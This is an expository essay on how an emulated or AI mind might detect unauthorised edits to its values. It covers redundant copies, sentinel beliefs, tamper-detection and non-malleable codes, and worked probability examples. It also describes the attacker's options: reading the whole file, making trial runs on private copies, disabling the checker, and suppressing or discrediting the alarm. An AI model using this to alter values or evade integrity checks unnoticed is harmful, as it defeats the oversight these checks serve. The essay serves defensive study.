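# Redundant copies and sentinel beliefs as a way for a mind to detect tampering with its values

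## What it means to tamper with a mind's values, and to notice it from inside

A mind that exists as data, such as an emulated human brain or an AI system, has memories and values that someone else could in principle rewrite. Tampering is changing them without approval from the mind or anyone with a rightful say over it. The editor is whoever makes the change, whatever their motive. The mind might notice tampering by using redundant copies and sentinel beliefs. A redundant copy is a second record of a memory or value, stored so that the mind can compare it with the first. A sentinel belief, or canary, is a belief that the mind holds only because an edit would probably disturb it. Both methods depend on the editor missing a copy or disturbing a sentinel, which would reveal the edit.

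Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, and nobody appears to have published a scheme of copies and sentinels for a digital mind. Other fields have studied the parts, however. Coding theory, the mathematics of storing data so that errors can be detected, covers copies, and computer security covers planted tripwires and attackers who expect them. Applying either field to a mind is reasoning by analogy, and the analogy is stronger in some places than in others.

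### How a mind can be a file

A mind stored as data is usually pictured as a whole brain emulation. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) describe scanning a particular brain in detail, building a software model of it, and running the model on suitable hardware, where it should behave in essentially the same way as the original. In their terms, a simulation reproduces outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those results at some level of detail. If a woman keeps her promises because of the way certain neurons connect, an emulation of her has counterparts of those connections, which cause it to keep promises too.

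Sandberg and Bostrom also define simulation and emulation formally. A system has a state x(t) at step t. Given an input I, it moves to its next state by a fixed rule, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and produces an output O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates the first if its outputs match within some tolerance. It emulates the first if it also runs on the same rule f, allowing for a relabelling of the states.

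This shows why an edit need not feel like anything. Suppose an editor pauses the emulation at step t, replaces x(t) with a slightly different state x\*(t) in which one commitment is missing, and restarts it. The next state is f(I, x\*(t)), which does not depend on the old state x(t). The mind has experiences before the pause and after the restart, but none of the change itself. It can learn about the edit only from whatever the editor left unaltered in x\*(t) or from later input.

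Unlike brains, emulations permit such pauses. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg points out that one could stop an emulation, delete it and restore it from a backup, losing any memories formed since. A restored emulation could work out from an accurate clock that time had passed, but not what had happened to its values in the meantime.

An AI system whose learned parameters are stored in a file is in much the same position. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* describes how people could preserve whole minds, emulated or newly designed, and consult them about later decisions, making the stored minds a kind of institution. Anyone who wanted to influence those decisions would have a reason to edit the minds.

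Someone with access to the file that stores a mind may not know what to change in it. Sandberg and Bostrom take as a working hypothesis that engineers could emulate a brain without understanding it as a whole, if they had a database of its low-level details and the local rules that update its state from moment to moment. If so, someone might have every number in an emulated person without knowing which ones make up her loyalty to a friend.

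Not every change is tampering. Minds learn, forget and are persuaded by good arguments, and Sandberg and Bostrom expect even faithful emulations to drift apart through noise and chaotic dynamics. A check that required the whole state to stay constant would therefore go off all the time, so it has to watch particular items that ought to stay the same. Even then, it can detect only that an item changed, not whether the change was approved, because approval depends on how the change came about. Two emulations might end up with identical data, one after a revision it asked for and the other after a break-in. To call the second case tampering, someone has to know what that emulation had agreed to.

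### Preventing, detecting and repairing

To prevent an edit is to make sure that nobody can alter the stored state and still run it. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist, works out a design in *Secure homes for digital people*. He would put the emulated person, along with a private virtual home, inside a program that outsiders can run but cannot usefully read. In the version he sketches for a long-running mind, a controller holds a secret key, and at each step it does the following:

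- it verifies that the stored state carries a valid signature made with the key;
- it decrypts the state and computes the person's next moment from it;
- it encrypts and signs the result and hands it back for storage.

An editor who changes the stored state cannot forge the signature, so the controller will not run the altered version. The person therefore never wakes up with the edits and has nothing to notice.

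Christiano estimates that the strongest form of this protection would slow a digital person down by a factor of something like ten billion. He would not be surprised if cleverer methods reduced that to a factor of two, but he also finds 10 or 10,000 plausible, and he expects that most digital people would never have such protection. It can also fail if someone breaks the cryptography, finds a flaw in the software of the home, or talks the person into handing over her own code. And an old snapshot still has a valid signature, so an attacker can rewind the person and try different inputs until one draws the response he wants. He doesn't edit her directly, but she loses memories and may end up agreeing to something she had always refused.

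Earlier saved states of a digital mind could help repair its values after an edit. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively suggest that these states could examine later modifications, observe their effects, and approve or veto them. The earlier self would still have the old values to judge by. But someone has to keep the saved state out of the editor's reach, and someone has to activate it, because a mind that doesn't suspect an edit won't ask for its own backup.

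Detection comes between prevention and repair, and is a more modest aim than either. It applies when prevention was impractical or has failed, and it gives someone a reason to attempt repair. A mind could detect tampering and still be badly off, since it might learn that something had changed without learning what used to be there. But that would be enough for it to postpone an irreversible decision and ask for help.

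### Where the question comes from

People have long worried that uploaded minds could be broken into. *The Perils and the Promises of Mind Uploading*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, expects hackers to be a constant danger and suggests giving an upload strong encryption, a location-finder and a self-erase function in case of theft. These are sensible precautions against theft, but only the encryption might help against an intruder who altered the mind where it was and left it there.

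In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that the danger of emulation depends on whether attackers or defenders have the upper hand in computer security, which specialists dispute. If owners can enforce their property rights in computing time, emulation looks comparatively safe. If computing time is easy to steal, emulations are more likely to destabilise world politics when they arrive. Whether researchers should work in the open depends on the same condition. Openness helps if the machines that run emulations can be kept secure, but may do harm if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour openness.

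Their conclusions concern theft, geopolitics and research policy, but a self-check for edited values is only a short step further, since an attacker who controls the machine can presumably write to the mind on it as well as steal its time. One of their weaker predictions is that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. Scanning early would also leave an attacker with a file he could not interpret. But the defender would have the same file, and a mind that cannot locate a value in its own storage will find it hard to copy that value deliberately.

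All of this depends on brain emulation, which may never arrive. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015), Eckersley, then chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, considered the technology extremely speculative and worth thinking about mainly because the stakes could be so high. One risk he named was that rival groups of emulations might fear one another and attack first. An editor could therefore be another emulation, or it could be a thief or the lawful owner of the hardware. What a check can achieve depends heavily on what that editor can do.

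Philosophers came to the subject through the idea of vulnerability. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, observes that an emulation's mental states "can be erased or changed by anybody with access" to the system that runs it. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, builds on this using a definition from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. Roughly, B is vulnerable to A when B lacks something needed for a flourishing life and can get it only from A, who is free to withhold it. Chomanski treats each condition as a matter of degree, so B becomes less vulnerable if there are more independent suppliers or if A's freedom is limited.

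Chomanski tests intuitions about this by imagining a device, hidden in a person's body, that can completely alter their personality, intelligence and moods by remote control. A genie offers a man called Balthasar the chance to bring a frozen embryo to life as a child, provided that the child carries the device and Balthasar alone controls it. Chomanski thinks accepting the offer is permissible if everyone in Balthasar's world reliably does what justice requires, but plainly wrong if everyone there is selfish and cruel. He concludes that whether it is permissible to create emulations depends on what others can be expected to do with their power, and he looks to institutions for protection, preferably several competing ones.

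Institutions usually learn of abuse through complaints, and the device is troubling partly because it could prevent them. A child whose controller had made her docile might sincerely tell an inspector that she had nothing to report. A self-check would help by limiting the controller's freedom to act unobserved, which on Chomanski's graded account makes the child less vulnerable. Bostrom and Shulman describe the same vulnerability at the scale of a society, writing that where most of the population is digital, a security breach could mean mass murder or mass alteration. Mass alteration could be harder to notice, because nobody would be missing and the altered people might be content.

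### The edited mind as its own judge

Bostrom and Shulman write that people who choose to modify their own motives may overlook a drawback and then refuse to undo the change, because the new motives are "self-protective". An edit that the mind did not choose has the same effect. The mind examines its values using its current values and memories, and if the editor has done a competent job, it finds nothing wrong.

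Suppose an emulated woman is the trustee of an archive of private papers and has committed never to release it without the consent of two families. She knows that her mind is a file that someone could edit, so she keeps 20 copies of the commitment in different parts of her memory. She also holds 200 sentinel beliefs, whose only use to her is that an edit to the commitment would probably disturb them. An editor wants to remove the commitment so that she will hand over the archive when somebody asks and believe that the decision was her own.

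Suppose the precautions are absent and he succeeds. The trustee wonders whether anyone has interfered with her. She asks herself whether she is bound to consult the families, and finds that she is not. She asks whether she would mind having lost such a commitment, but the commitment itself was most of what would have made her mind. She may also ask whether her present values feel like her own. They do, because the edited state also produces the sense of familiarity. She answers each question honestly, but she has no access to the earlier standard by which her present values would look wrong.

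Detection may still be possible, but the puzzle shows that the evidence has to come from something the edit did not reach. Some such evidence would probably exist even if the trustee had prepared nothing, because a serious commitment is usually tied to other memories and habits. She may remember the day she made it, or routinely put off people who ask for the papers. An editor who removed only the commitment would leave these behind. But an honest change of heart could also leave her remembering a promise that no longer seems to bind her. The trustee would be safer with evidence that a change of heart could not explain, which her copies and sentinels are meant to supply. How often people or language models notice that someone has altered their earlier answers is a question for experiments.

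### The record, the checker and the alarm

Redundant copies can reveal tampering only when something compares them. Any self-check has a record, a checker and an alarm. Here, the record is the 20 copies and the 200 sentinels, together with what they should contain. The checker is the process that compares the copies or inspects the sentinels, and the alarm is its report of a mismatch. An editor can attack any of the three.

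Redundancy makes the record harder for him to attack, because he has to find all 20 copies and change them in the same way. If he misses one that still contains the promise, the copies won't match. He also has to leave the sentinels unchanged or restore them afterwards.

He may prefer to leave the record alone and rewrite the checker so that it compares the first copy with itself, or always returns "no mismatch". The 19 copies he never touched still have the right contents, but nobody reads them. If the trustee has a single checker, this may take one change instead of 20, and it would be no harder with 2,000 copies. She could add a second checker to check the first, but the same editor could change that too, because it is also stored data.

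He can attack the alarm even if the record and the checker both survive. He can block the report, or delay it until the archive is out. He can also let it through but change how the trustee interprets it, for instance by planting a belief that the checker often gives false alarms after routine maintenance. She would then receive an accurate report that 19 copies of a promise disagree with the first, and dismiss it as a false alarm.

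## Stating what the editor can do, and what no code can then detect

Whether 20 copies and 200 sentinels protect the trustee depends on what her editor can do. They might expose an intruder who deletes the first copy he finds, but fail against one who reads her whole file before changing it. Anyone who designs a self-check therefore has to specify the editor's abilities before claiming that the check works. Coding theorists do this routinely, and they have proved that some editors' changes can't be detected, however the value is stored.

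### Five editors

Nobody appears to have ranked the possible editors of a digital mind, but the kinds of attackers assumed in coding theory and security research suggest an order. Each editor in this list can also do everything the earlier ones can.

1. A blind editor changes stored data without reading them.
2. A partial editor finds and reads some of the copies and sentinels.
3. A full-read editor can inspect every part of the mind's stored state.
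4. An editor with trial runs can also run a copy of the edited mind in private, to see whether it raises an alarm, before he touches the original.
5. An editor who controls the mind's input also decides what it hears from outside, so he can forge the letter or the backup that would have contradicted his edit.

Blind editing can happen when a message is encrypted. *Detection of Algebraic Manipulation with Applications to Robust Secret Sharing* (Cramer, Dodis and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a one-time pad, which hides a message perfectly by adding a random string to it. An attacker who cannot read the result can still add a string of his own, and the recipient will decrypt an altered message without noticing. Encrypting the trustee's file would hide her commitment from an intruder, but would not by itself stop him from changing it.

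The trustee can't tell from her own storage which of these editors she faces, because copying ordinary data leaves the original unchanged. Broadbent, Kapshikar and Rochette (2026), in *Keyless secrecy against bounded adversaries*, use this fact to show that without a secret key, no classical (non-quantum) code can keep a message from an eavesdropper who has unlimited time afterwards. The eavesdropper copies the message, passes on the original and decodes the copy later. An editor could likewise copy the trustee's file, study the copy for months, and come back to make one well-chosen change. A designer who assumes a blind editor is therefore relying on facts about who can access the storage, which the mind cannot confirm from inside.

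A full-read editor may still not understand what he reads. Trial runs would help, because he could change something, ask the copy for the archive, and see what it did. He needs them less if the code is published, since he can then work out whether the decoder will flag a change.

The ranking leaves out how an editor can change a record, which matters a good deal. Some editors can only add an amount to whatever is stored, as with the one-time pad, while others can replace it outright. A blind editor who can replace a whole record is more dangerous than his place at the top of the list suggests.

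### The tampering experiment

Dziembowski, Pietrzak and Wichs (2010), in *Non-Malleable Codes*, describe the situation as a "tampering experiment" in three steps:

1. An encoder turns a value s into a stored record c = Enc(s), usually with the help of fresh random numbers.
2. The editor picks a function T from the tampering family, the set of changes that the designer assumes he can make, and replaces c with T(c).
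3. A decoder reads the altered record and returns Dec(T(c)), which is either a value or the verdict "tampered".

Here the record is everything the trustee has stored to protect one value, including copies. The decoder is her checker, and the output "tampered" is the alarm.

A good code has to meet two requirements. If nobody edits the record, the decoder must always return the right value, so Dec(Enc(s)) = s. If the editor applies any T in the family, the decoder must return either s or "tampered", except with some small probability ε:

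Pr[Dec(T(Enc(s))) is s or "tampered"] ≥ 1 − ε.

*Tamper Detection Against Unitary Operators* (Boddu and Kapshikar, 2021) calls this relaxed tamper detection. In the strict version, the decoder has to return "tampered" even if the value has survived. The relaxed version is enough to keep the trustee to her promise, but with the strict version she would also learn that somebody had tried to remove it.

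Traditional codes are designed for an editor who can change only a limited number of symbols. For instance, a record of 20 identical symbols exposes any change to 19 or fewer of them. Tamper-detection codes instead restrict how the editor can arrive at the change, but allow him to alter every symbol. This suits a deliberate editor better, since he has no reason to keep the number of changes below a code's limit.

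Dziembowski and colleagues place the decoder in a tamper-proof circuit and expose only the memory. They note that no security is possible against an attacker who can swap the computation for one that outputs the secret. Their assumption is generous, because a mind in ordinary computer memory has no such circuit unless somebody supplies one. The positive results below therefore cover only attacks on the record, not on the checker or the alarm.

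### Two edits that no code can expose

Suppose the editor wants the trustee to hold some other value s′, such as "release the archive to anyone who asks". He computes a valid record of it, c′ = Enc(s′), and writes that over whatever she has stored. His function is T(c) = c′ for every c. Then

Dec(T(Enc(s))) = Dec(c′) = s′,

because the decoder must return s′ when it reads a valid encoding of s′. The result is neither s nor "tampered", so detection fails, and it fails every time.

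This proof doesn't depend on the details of the code. If the trustee had sincerely held s′ from the beginning, her storage could have contained the same c′, so the decoder can't tell the two histories apart. Extra copies make c′ longer but don't change the argument. The editor needs to know the encoding method and be able to replace the entire record, but he doesn't have to read anything. A designer who assumes he lacks either that knowledge or that ability should say so.

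Overwriting is crude, though. If the record also holds the trustee's promise to look after her sister, a ready-made replacement would probably lose it, and the sister might ask questions. A full-read editor can be more careful. He decodes the record, makes whatever change g he wants to the value, and encodes the result, so that T(c) = Enc(g(Dec(c))). Then

Dec(T(Enc(s))) = Dec(Enc(g(s))) = g(s),

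which again is neither s nor "tampered" whenever g changes s. Cheraghchi and Guruswami, in *Capacity of Non-Malleable Codes*, illustrate this with an editor who flips only the last bit of a message and re-encodes the rest as it was. Random numbers in the encoder don't stop him, because he can draw new ones.

According to Broadbent and colleagues, the difficulty arises because, without a key, the rightful reader and the attacker hold the same record and know the same method, so the attacker can do anything the reader can do to recover the message. Detection needs some difference between them, and the obvious candidate is a secret key that the editor can't reach. However, *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) shows that even a keyed check on binary data fails once the editor can change more than half the bits, if the check must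 also treat random data as never marked.

Broadbent and colleagues instead rely on a difference in computing power between the honest parties and the attacker. The recipient gives up if the message has not arrived by a deadline, which leaves the attacker too little time to decode and re-encode it. The honest parties must be able to do more computation than the attacker can do before the deadline. No single scheme works against every attacker, since a fast enough one can always finish the re-encoding. A digital mind would have trouble enforcing a deadline, because an editor can pause the trustee and spend a week on the edit. The trustee would need a clock that the editor could not reset.

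### Edits that a code can expose

Jafargholi and Wichs worked out how much remains possible once overwriting and similar edits are out of the way. In *Tamper Detection and Continuous Non-Malleable Codes* (2014), they proved that a code with strict tamper detection exists if the tampering family meets three conditions. For records of n bits, and in the form in which Boddu and Kapshikar restate the theorem:

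- the family contains fewer than 2^(2^(αn)) functions, for some constant α below 1;
- each function leaves only a few records unchanged;
- each function, applied to a random record, gives outputs that vary enough, so that no single output is likely (the technical term is high min-entropy).

The limit on size is less strict than it looks. If records are only 20 bits long, for example, there are about a million possible records and about 2^21,000,000 functions that turn records into records. With α = 0.9, the limit is 2^262,144 functions, far more than anyone could list but a tiny share of the total.

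For a mind, the important thing about the limit is that the designer fixes the family of edits first and then chooses a code to suit it. The re-encoding edit can satisfy the other two conditions, since it may leave no record unchanged and give widely varying outputs. It normally falls outside a small family because it has to be made for one particular code. If the designer chooses a code at random after fixing the list of edits, the list is very unlikely to contain the re-encoding edit for that code. But an editor who studies the trustee's code before writing his tool isn't confined to the list. The size condition is therefore close to an assumption that he hasn't tailored his methods to her. That assumption might be reasonable for an editor who runs the same program on thousands of emulations, each with its own randomly chosen code, but it is a poor one for an editor who wants this particular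 archive.

The condition about unchanged records excludes edits that usually do nothing. For example, a program might delete promises about archives and leave minds without such a promise unchanged. In those minds, the record is the same before and after the program runs, so no decoder could report the attempt. This is a success by the relaxed standard, because the value is intact and the mind lacks only a warning.

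The requirement of varied outputs matters more. It rules out overwriting and similar edits, such as picking one of a dozen ready-made records. Unfortunately, an editor would naturally make such edits. Someone carrying out the mass alteration that Bostrom and Shulman worry about might well write the same obedient values into everyone. Each altered mind would then hold a valid record and detect no tampering. An outsider who compared the minds might notice that thousands of them now stored the same record.

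In *Towards Universal Quantum Tamper Detection* (2025), Broadbent, Kapshikar and Rochette summarise the theorem by saying that doing nothing and overwriting are the only bad families for a classical editor. This is a fair summary within the size limit, but that limit excludes re-encoding, so the summary offers no reassurance about re-encoding to someone designing for a mind.

Jafargholi and Wichs show that suitable codes exist for very large families of tampering functions, but nobody knows in general how to build them efficiently. Efficient codes are known for smaller families, of at most 2 to the power of some polynomial in n functions. One example in Jafargholi and Wichs is the family of all low-degree polynomials except the constant ones and the one that returns its input unchanged.

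Quantum storage would change some of these limits. In 2025, Broadbent and colleagues found quantum codes that meet the relaxed standard against all classical overwriting functions, and in 2026 they extended this to any sufficiently small family that the designer fixes in advance. An editor who knows the code and has enough time can still decode the data, change it and re-encode it. The emulations that Sandberg and Bostrom describe would be ordinary files, so quantum codes would not apply to them.

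### A small code, worked through

Cramer and colleagues designed their code, called an algebraic manipulation detection code, for storage that an editor can't read and can alter only by adding amounts to what is there. A small version uses arithmetic modulo 101, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 101.

Let the value s be a number from 0 to 100. The encoder draws a random number x from the same range and computes a tag

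t = x^3 + s·x (modulo 101).

The record is the triple (s, x, t). To check it, the decoder recomputes the tag from the stored s and x. If the result matches the stored tag t, the decoder returns s; otherwise it returns "tampered".

In this example, 7 stands for "ask both families first" and 8 for "release on request". The trustee stores s = 7 and draws x = 5 at random. Her tag is 125 + 35 = 160, which is 59 modulo 101, so her record is (7, 5, 59).

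The editor wants to turn the 7 into an 8. The correct tag for the new value is x^3 + 8x, which is x more than the old tag, so he has to add 1 to the value and x to the tag. If he is blind, he doesn't know x, and each of the 101 possibilities is equally likely, so whatever he adds to the tag will be right about once in 101 tries. This holds even if he knows the formula and knows that s is 7, so the trustee can make her promise public as long as x stays secret.

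He can improve his odds slightly by shifting x as well. Suppose he adds a to the value, b to x and e to the tag. The altered record passes if

x^3 + s·x + e = (x + b)^3 + (s + a)(x + b),

which simplifies to

3b·x^2 + (3b^2 + a)·x + b^3 + (s + a)·b − e = 0.

If b is not zero, this is a quadratic equation in x, which has at most two solutions modulo a prime such as 101. His best chance is therefore 2 in 101. For example, adding 1 to the value, 1 to x and 3 to the tag succeeds if x was 5 or 61 and triggers the alarm for the other 99 values of x.

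An editor who can read x passes every time. He sees that x is 5, adds 5 to the tag, and writes (8, 5, 64). A blind editor who can replace numbers instead of adding to them also passes every time. He can write (8, 1, 9), which is valid because 1 + 8 = 9, without knowing what was there before. A blind editor who can only add, but can make trial runs, can try the possible tag changes in order and will need 51 attempts on average.

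Larger numbers make a lucky guess less likely and take little extra storage. Cramer and colleagues' code needs fewer than 300 extra bits to protect a one-megabyte value with at most a 1 in 2^128 chance that an edit goes undetected, where earlier codes needed almost two megabytes. Storage is therefore not what makes tamper detection hard. But a longer x does not help once the editor can read it.

The code needs the random number. Boddu and Kapshikar give a short proof that a code without randomness fails even against an editor who only adds. The editor works out the records for the old and new values, subtracts the old from the new, and adds the difference to what is stored. In the small code, if x were always 5, he could add 5 to the tag without looking.

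The tag includes a cube so that the same recipe works for longer values. For a value that fits in one number, the simpler tag s·x would do. Suppose a value consists of two numbers, u and v, and the tag is u·x + v·x^2. An editor who knows u and v can add 1 to x, subtract 2v from u, and add u − v to the tag, and the altered record will pass for every x. If the tag also includes x^4, the same changes pass only when x satisfies a cubic equation, which has at most three solutions.

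This code can also deal with a partial editor if the trustee splits up her record. Cramer and colleagues apply it to secret sharing, in which several people each hold a piece of a secret and too small a group of them learns nothing. She could split each of her three numbers into 20 random pieces that add up to it modulo 101. An editor who found 19 pieces of each would still know nothing about x, and by altering them he could only shift the totals by amounts of his choosing. Like the blind editor, he would have at most a 2 in 101 chance of escaping detection. However, losing any one piece loses the promise, so this arrangement gives up the protection against loss that people usually want from keeping several copies.

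Other codes are designed to detect tampering even when the editor knows the random numbers used in encoding. *Detecting and Correcting Computationally Bounded Errors*, by Silbak and Wichs, studies editors with limited computing time. In one version, the encoder's random choices are fixed in advance and the editor knows them. Limiting the editor's time cannot be enough, because overwriting a whole record takes very little time. The editor must also be limited to changing only part of the record.

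### Breaking a value without steering it

Since no code can detect overwriting, Dziembowski and colleagues looked for a weaker but still useful guarantee. A code is non-malleable if a tampered record decodes either to the original value or to something unrelated to it. The editor can destroy the value, but he can't change it into a related value that he would prefer.

The formal definition of "unrelated" requires, for every function T in the tampering family, a probability distribution over possible outcomes that depends on T but not on s. The outcomes are the values, "tampered", and a special symbol "same", which stands for the original value, whatever it was. The code is non-malleable if, for every s, the result of decoding T(Enc(s)) follows this distribution almost exactly. Edits such as "reverse whatever she has promised" or "keep the promise but drop one of the two families" would violate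 the definition, because their outcomes depend on the promise.

Dziembowski and colleagues had devices such as signature cards in mind. An attacker can sometimes work out a card's secret key by making small changes to the key and watching how the card then behaves. If every successful change leaves the card with an unrelated key, he learns nothing about the original key from the card's behaviour.

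The guarantee is weaker for values than for keys, because an unrelated key is useless to an attacker but an unrelated value may be what he wants. Overwriting the trustee's promise with "release the archive to anyone who asks" counts as unrelated in the technical sense, since the new value is the same whatever the old one was. Cheraghchi and Guruswami point out that even a message stored with no encoding is non-malleable against overwriting alone. The guarantee is weakest for a yes-or-no value, where the editor can write the answer he wants. It gives more protection to a long and detailed set of commitments, if the editor wants to alter one clause and has no complete replacement ready. An unrelated result would then probably clash with the rest of the trustee's memories, and she might notice.

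In return, non-malleable codes protect against editors whom no detection code can handle. Dziembowski and colleagues built an efficient one by combining an algebraic manipulation detection code with a form of secret sharing. It protects against an editor who can leave each bit of the record alone, flip it, or set it to 0 or 1, but who decides about each bit without regard to the others. They believe that this kind of tampering includes most of the attacks that people have demonstrated in practice. Those attacks were on hardware, however, and someone editing a mind would presumably look at more than one bit at a time.

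They also proved that a non-malleable code exists for any tampering family even slightly smaller than the family of all functions. No code is non-malleable against the full family, because an editor who can apply any function can decode the value, change it to a related one, and re-encode it. As with detection, the designer has to specify the tampering family before designing the code.

A more promising arrangement for a mind is to divide the record into two parts that an editor must tamper with separately. Formally, T(c1, c2) = (T1(c1), T2(c2)). This is like having two accomplices, each with full access to one half of the trustee's record. Each can take as long as he likes to read his half and rewrite it completely, but he can't see the other half or talk to his partner once they have started. They can't decode and re-encode, because decoding takes both halves. They can still overwrite the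 record by agreeing beforehand on a valid record of another value and each writing his share, so detection remains impossible. Non-malleability is possible, and Cheraghchi and Guruswami showed that it requires a record about twice as long as the value, and that codes exist that come as close to this length as one likes. They did not give an explicit construction.

Keeping the halves apart is difficult. If both are in the same computer, one full-read editor can do the work of both accomplices. Even if they are in separate computers, the trustee has to bring them together whenever she consults her promise. The way she divides the record matters too. If she puts a complete copy of the promise in each half, each accomplice can read it on his own. If they have agreed to delete any mention of the families, both will make the same change, so the copies will still match and her checker will find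 nothing wrong.

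## Making copies of a value that can be checked against one another

The trustee's simplest precaution is to store her promise twice. If one record is a promise to consult both families and the other is a promise to release the papers on request, she knows that something has changed, but not which record is the old one or whether an editor or a failing disk caused the change.

With three or more copies she can also take a vote. Suppose she keeps 5 copies, and random damage flips each one with probability 0.1, independently of the rest. The majority is wrong only when 3 or more have flipped, which has probability

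10 × 0.1^3 × 0.9^2 + 5 × 0.1^4 × 0.9 + 0.1^5 ≈ 0.0086,

or about 0.9%. With 9 copies the figure falls to about 0.09%. A vote among unreliable copies can therefore be far more reliable than any one of them, and it also tells her which version to restore.

### Random damage and deliberate edits

Part of Forethought's case for very long-lived values is that if random damage strikes copies separately, the chance that it changes the majority falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. Efficient error-correcting codes achieve the same reliability with less storage. A similar method protects computation by splitting the work into parts, running each part on several machines, and passing on the most common result. The protected version of a w-step computation needs a number of steps proportional to w log w, which is feasible even when w is huge. Forethought also suggests that if the values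 of AI systems drift at random, many systems with slightly different backgrounds could vote on a question, and the majority view would cancel out the drift.

Forethought acknowledges that the argument assumes errors are independent, which is fair for small hardware faults but not for larger events. A meteor that hits a computer affects every bit at once, however well the data is coded. Keeping copies in distant places protects against the meteor and leaves only "global catastrophes or intelligent action" as threats. Tampering by an editor is intelligent action, so the argument gives the trustee no protection from him.

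Forethought adds that large-scale damage tends to be noticeable, often because it makes a system malfunction immediately. An editor would instead aim for a small change that has no effect until somebody asks for the archive. Error correction also doesn't cover changes that a mind makes by processing its data correctly. If a forged letter persuades the trustee that the families have released her from her promise, she may update all the copies herself, so they will still match.

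### The chance that an edit misses a copy

An editor who misses even one copy leaves a mismatch that can reveal the edit. Suppose he finds and changes each of the trustee's 20 copies with probability 0.9, independently of the others. He changes all of them with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the edit leaves a mismatch about 88% of the time. With 10 copies the chance of a mismatch would be 65%, and with 50 it would be 99.5%.

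A majority vote would be a mistake here. An editor with a 90% chance of finding each copy would change about 18 of the 20, and the chance that at least half would still contain the original promise is about 7 in a million. Software for repairing random damage would replace the minority copies with the majority version, which would finish the edit and remove the evidence. The checker should therefore report any disagreement and leave the copies as they are.

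Now suppose there is an even chance that the editor has a complete map of the copies. With the map he misses nothing, so the chance of a mismatch halves, to about 44%. In general, if he has the map with probability m, and otherwise finds each of n copies with probability q, the chance of a mismatch is

(1 − m)(1 − q^n).

Adding copies brings the second factor close to 1 but doesn't change the first. If m is one half, the trustee can't get above 50%, whether she has 20 copies or 20,000. The map probably exists, because her checker needs the copies' locations to compare them, and a full-read editor could find the map in the checker.

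The trustee is also less likely to detect tampering if the editor has a smaller advantage than a complete map. Suppose the editor is equally likely to have a good search tool, which finds each copy with probability 0.99, or a poor one, which finds each with probability 0.81. The average is still 0.9, but the chance of a mismatch drops from 88% to 58%. The good tool finds all 20 copies about 82% of the time. The poor tool misses more copies than before, but this hardly helps the trustee, since a single miss was already enough to produce a mismatch.

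### Five forms of one promise

More copies of the same kind are therefore less useful than copies that a single search won't find. The trustee could make some copies of the second kind by storing her promise in different forms. No published scheme compares such forms for a digital mind, so the table contains reasonable guesses.

| Form | How the checker could compare it | What might change every copy |
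|---|---|---|
| Identical record | Bit by bit | A search for one pattern |
| Stated rule, in varied wording | By judging whether two sentences mean the same | A search by meaning |
| Remembered episodes, such as the day she gave her word | By asking what they imply about the promise | A search for memories of the families or the archive |
| Judgements on cases | By putting old cases to her again and counting changed answers | Retraining whatever produces the judgements |
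| Trained habit, such as putting off people who ask for the papers | By staging a request and watching what she does | Retraining the behaviour |

Identical records are the easiest to compare, but also the easiest for an editor to find. A habit has no obvious location in storage, so it is hard to remove, but the trustee can check it only by acting it out. If she and the families agree to change the promise, she has to update every copy, and a habit takes longer to change than a record.

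The less exact forms raise false alarms. Suppose she gives the same answer to an old case 95% of the time when nobody has edited her. With 20 cases, she will give at least one different answer in 64% of the checks. If the checker ignores up to three changed answers, false alarms fall to about 1.6% of checks, but an edit that changes only three answers goes undetected.

Storing copies in different forms can protect a value better than adding more copies in the same form. Suppose that, for each form, the editor has a 60% chance of owning a tool that finds every copy in that form. If the trustee has 20 identical records, the editor misses something 40% of the time, and a hundred more records make no difference. If the trustee has one copy in each of five forms, the editor needs all five tools. If the chances are independent, the probability that he has them all is 0.6^5, or about 8%, so the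 five copies leave a mismatch about 92% of the time.

Goertzel, in *Goals That Grow Back*, makes a stronger claim for values that a mind holds in many forms. He distinguishes between storing a goal as a sentence and possessing it. If someone deletes the sentence, a system that possesses the goal rebuilds it through its ordinary thinking, remembering and self-repair. In his example, a person's honesty consists partly in noticing deceptions, finding that evasion takes effort, and remembering how lies have hurt her. He proposes to measure this ability to rebuild by copying an AI system into a sandbox, deleting parts of a goal, and timing how long the goal takes to recover. He has a mathematical theory of such recovery, but says the experiments are still to come.

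Regrowth would help the trustee keep her promise, but it could also hide the tampering. If the deleted rule grew back from her memories, the mismatch would disappear, so she would want a log of every repair. Repair also depends on the memories that remain, so if the editor had altered most of the related ones, it might rebuild his version of the promise. Goertzel points out that an adversary can leave the goal alone, deprive the repair process of resources, and wait for ordinary forgetting to erase the goal.

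### Programs written separately that failed together

The 92% depends on the editor's five tools being independent, so that having one doesn't make him more likely to have another. Software engineers made a similar assumption about N-version programming, in which several people each write a program from the same specification and a voter picks the majority output. They hoped that separately written programs would fail on different inputs.

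*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the full results of an experiment testing whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a trusted version.

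Individually, six of the programs never failed, and the rest succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that this would have happened on about 127 tests if the programs had failed independently. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers.

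Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their original conclusion concerned only one small program, and they allowed that the method might still work, though less well than the theory of independent failures predicts.

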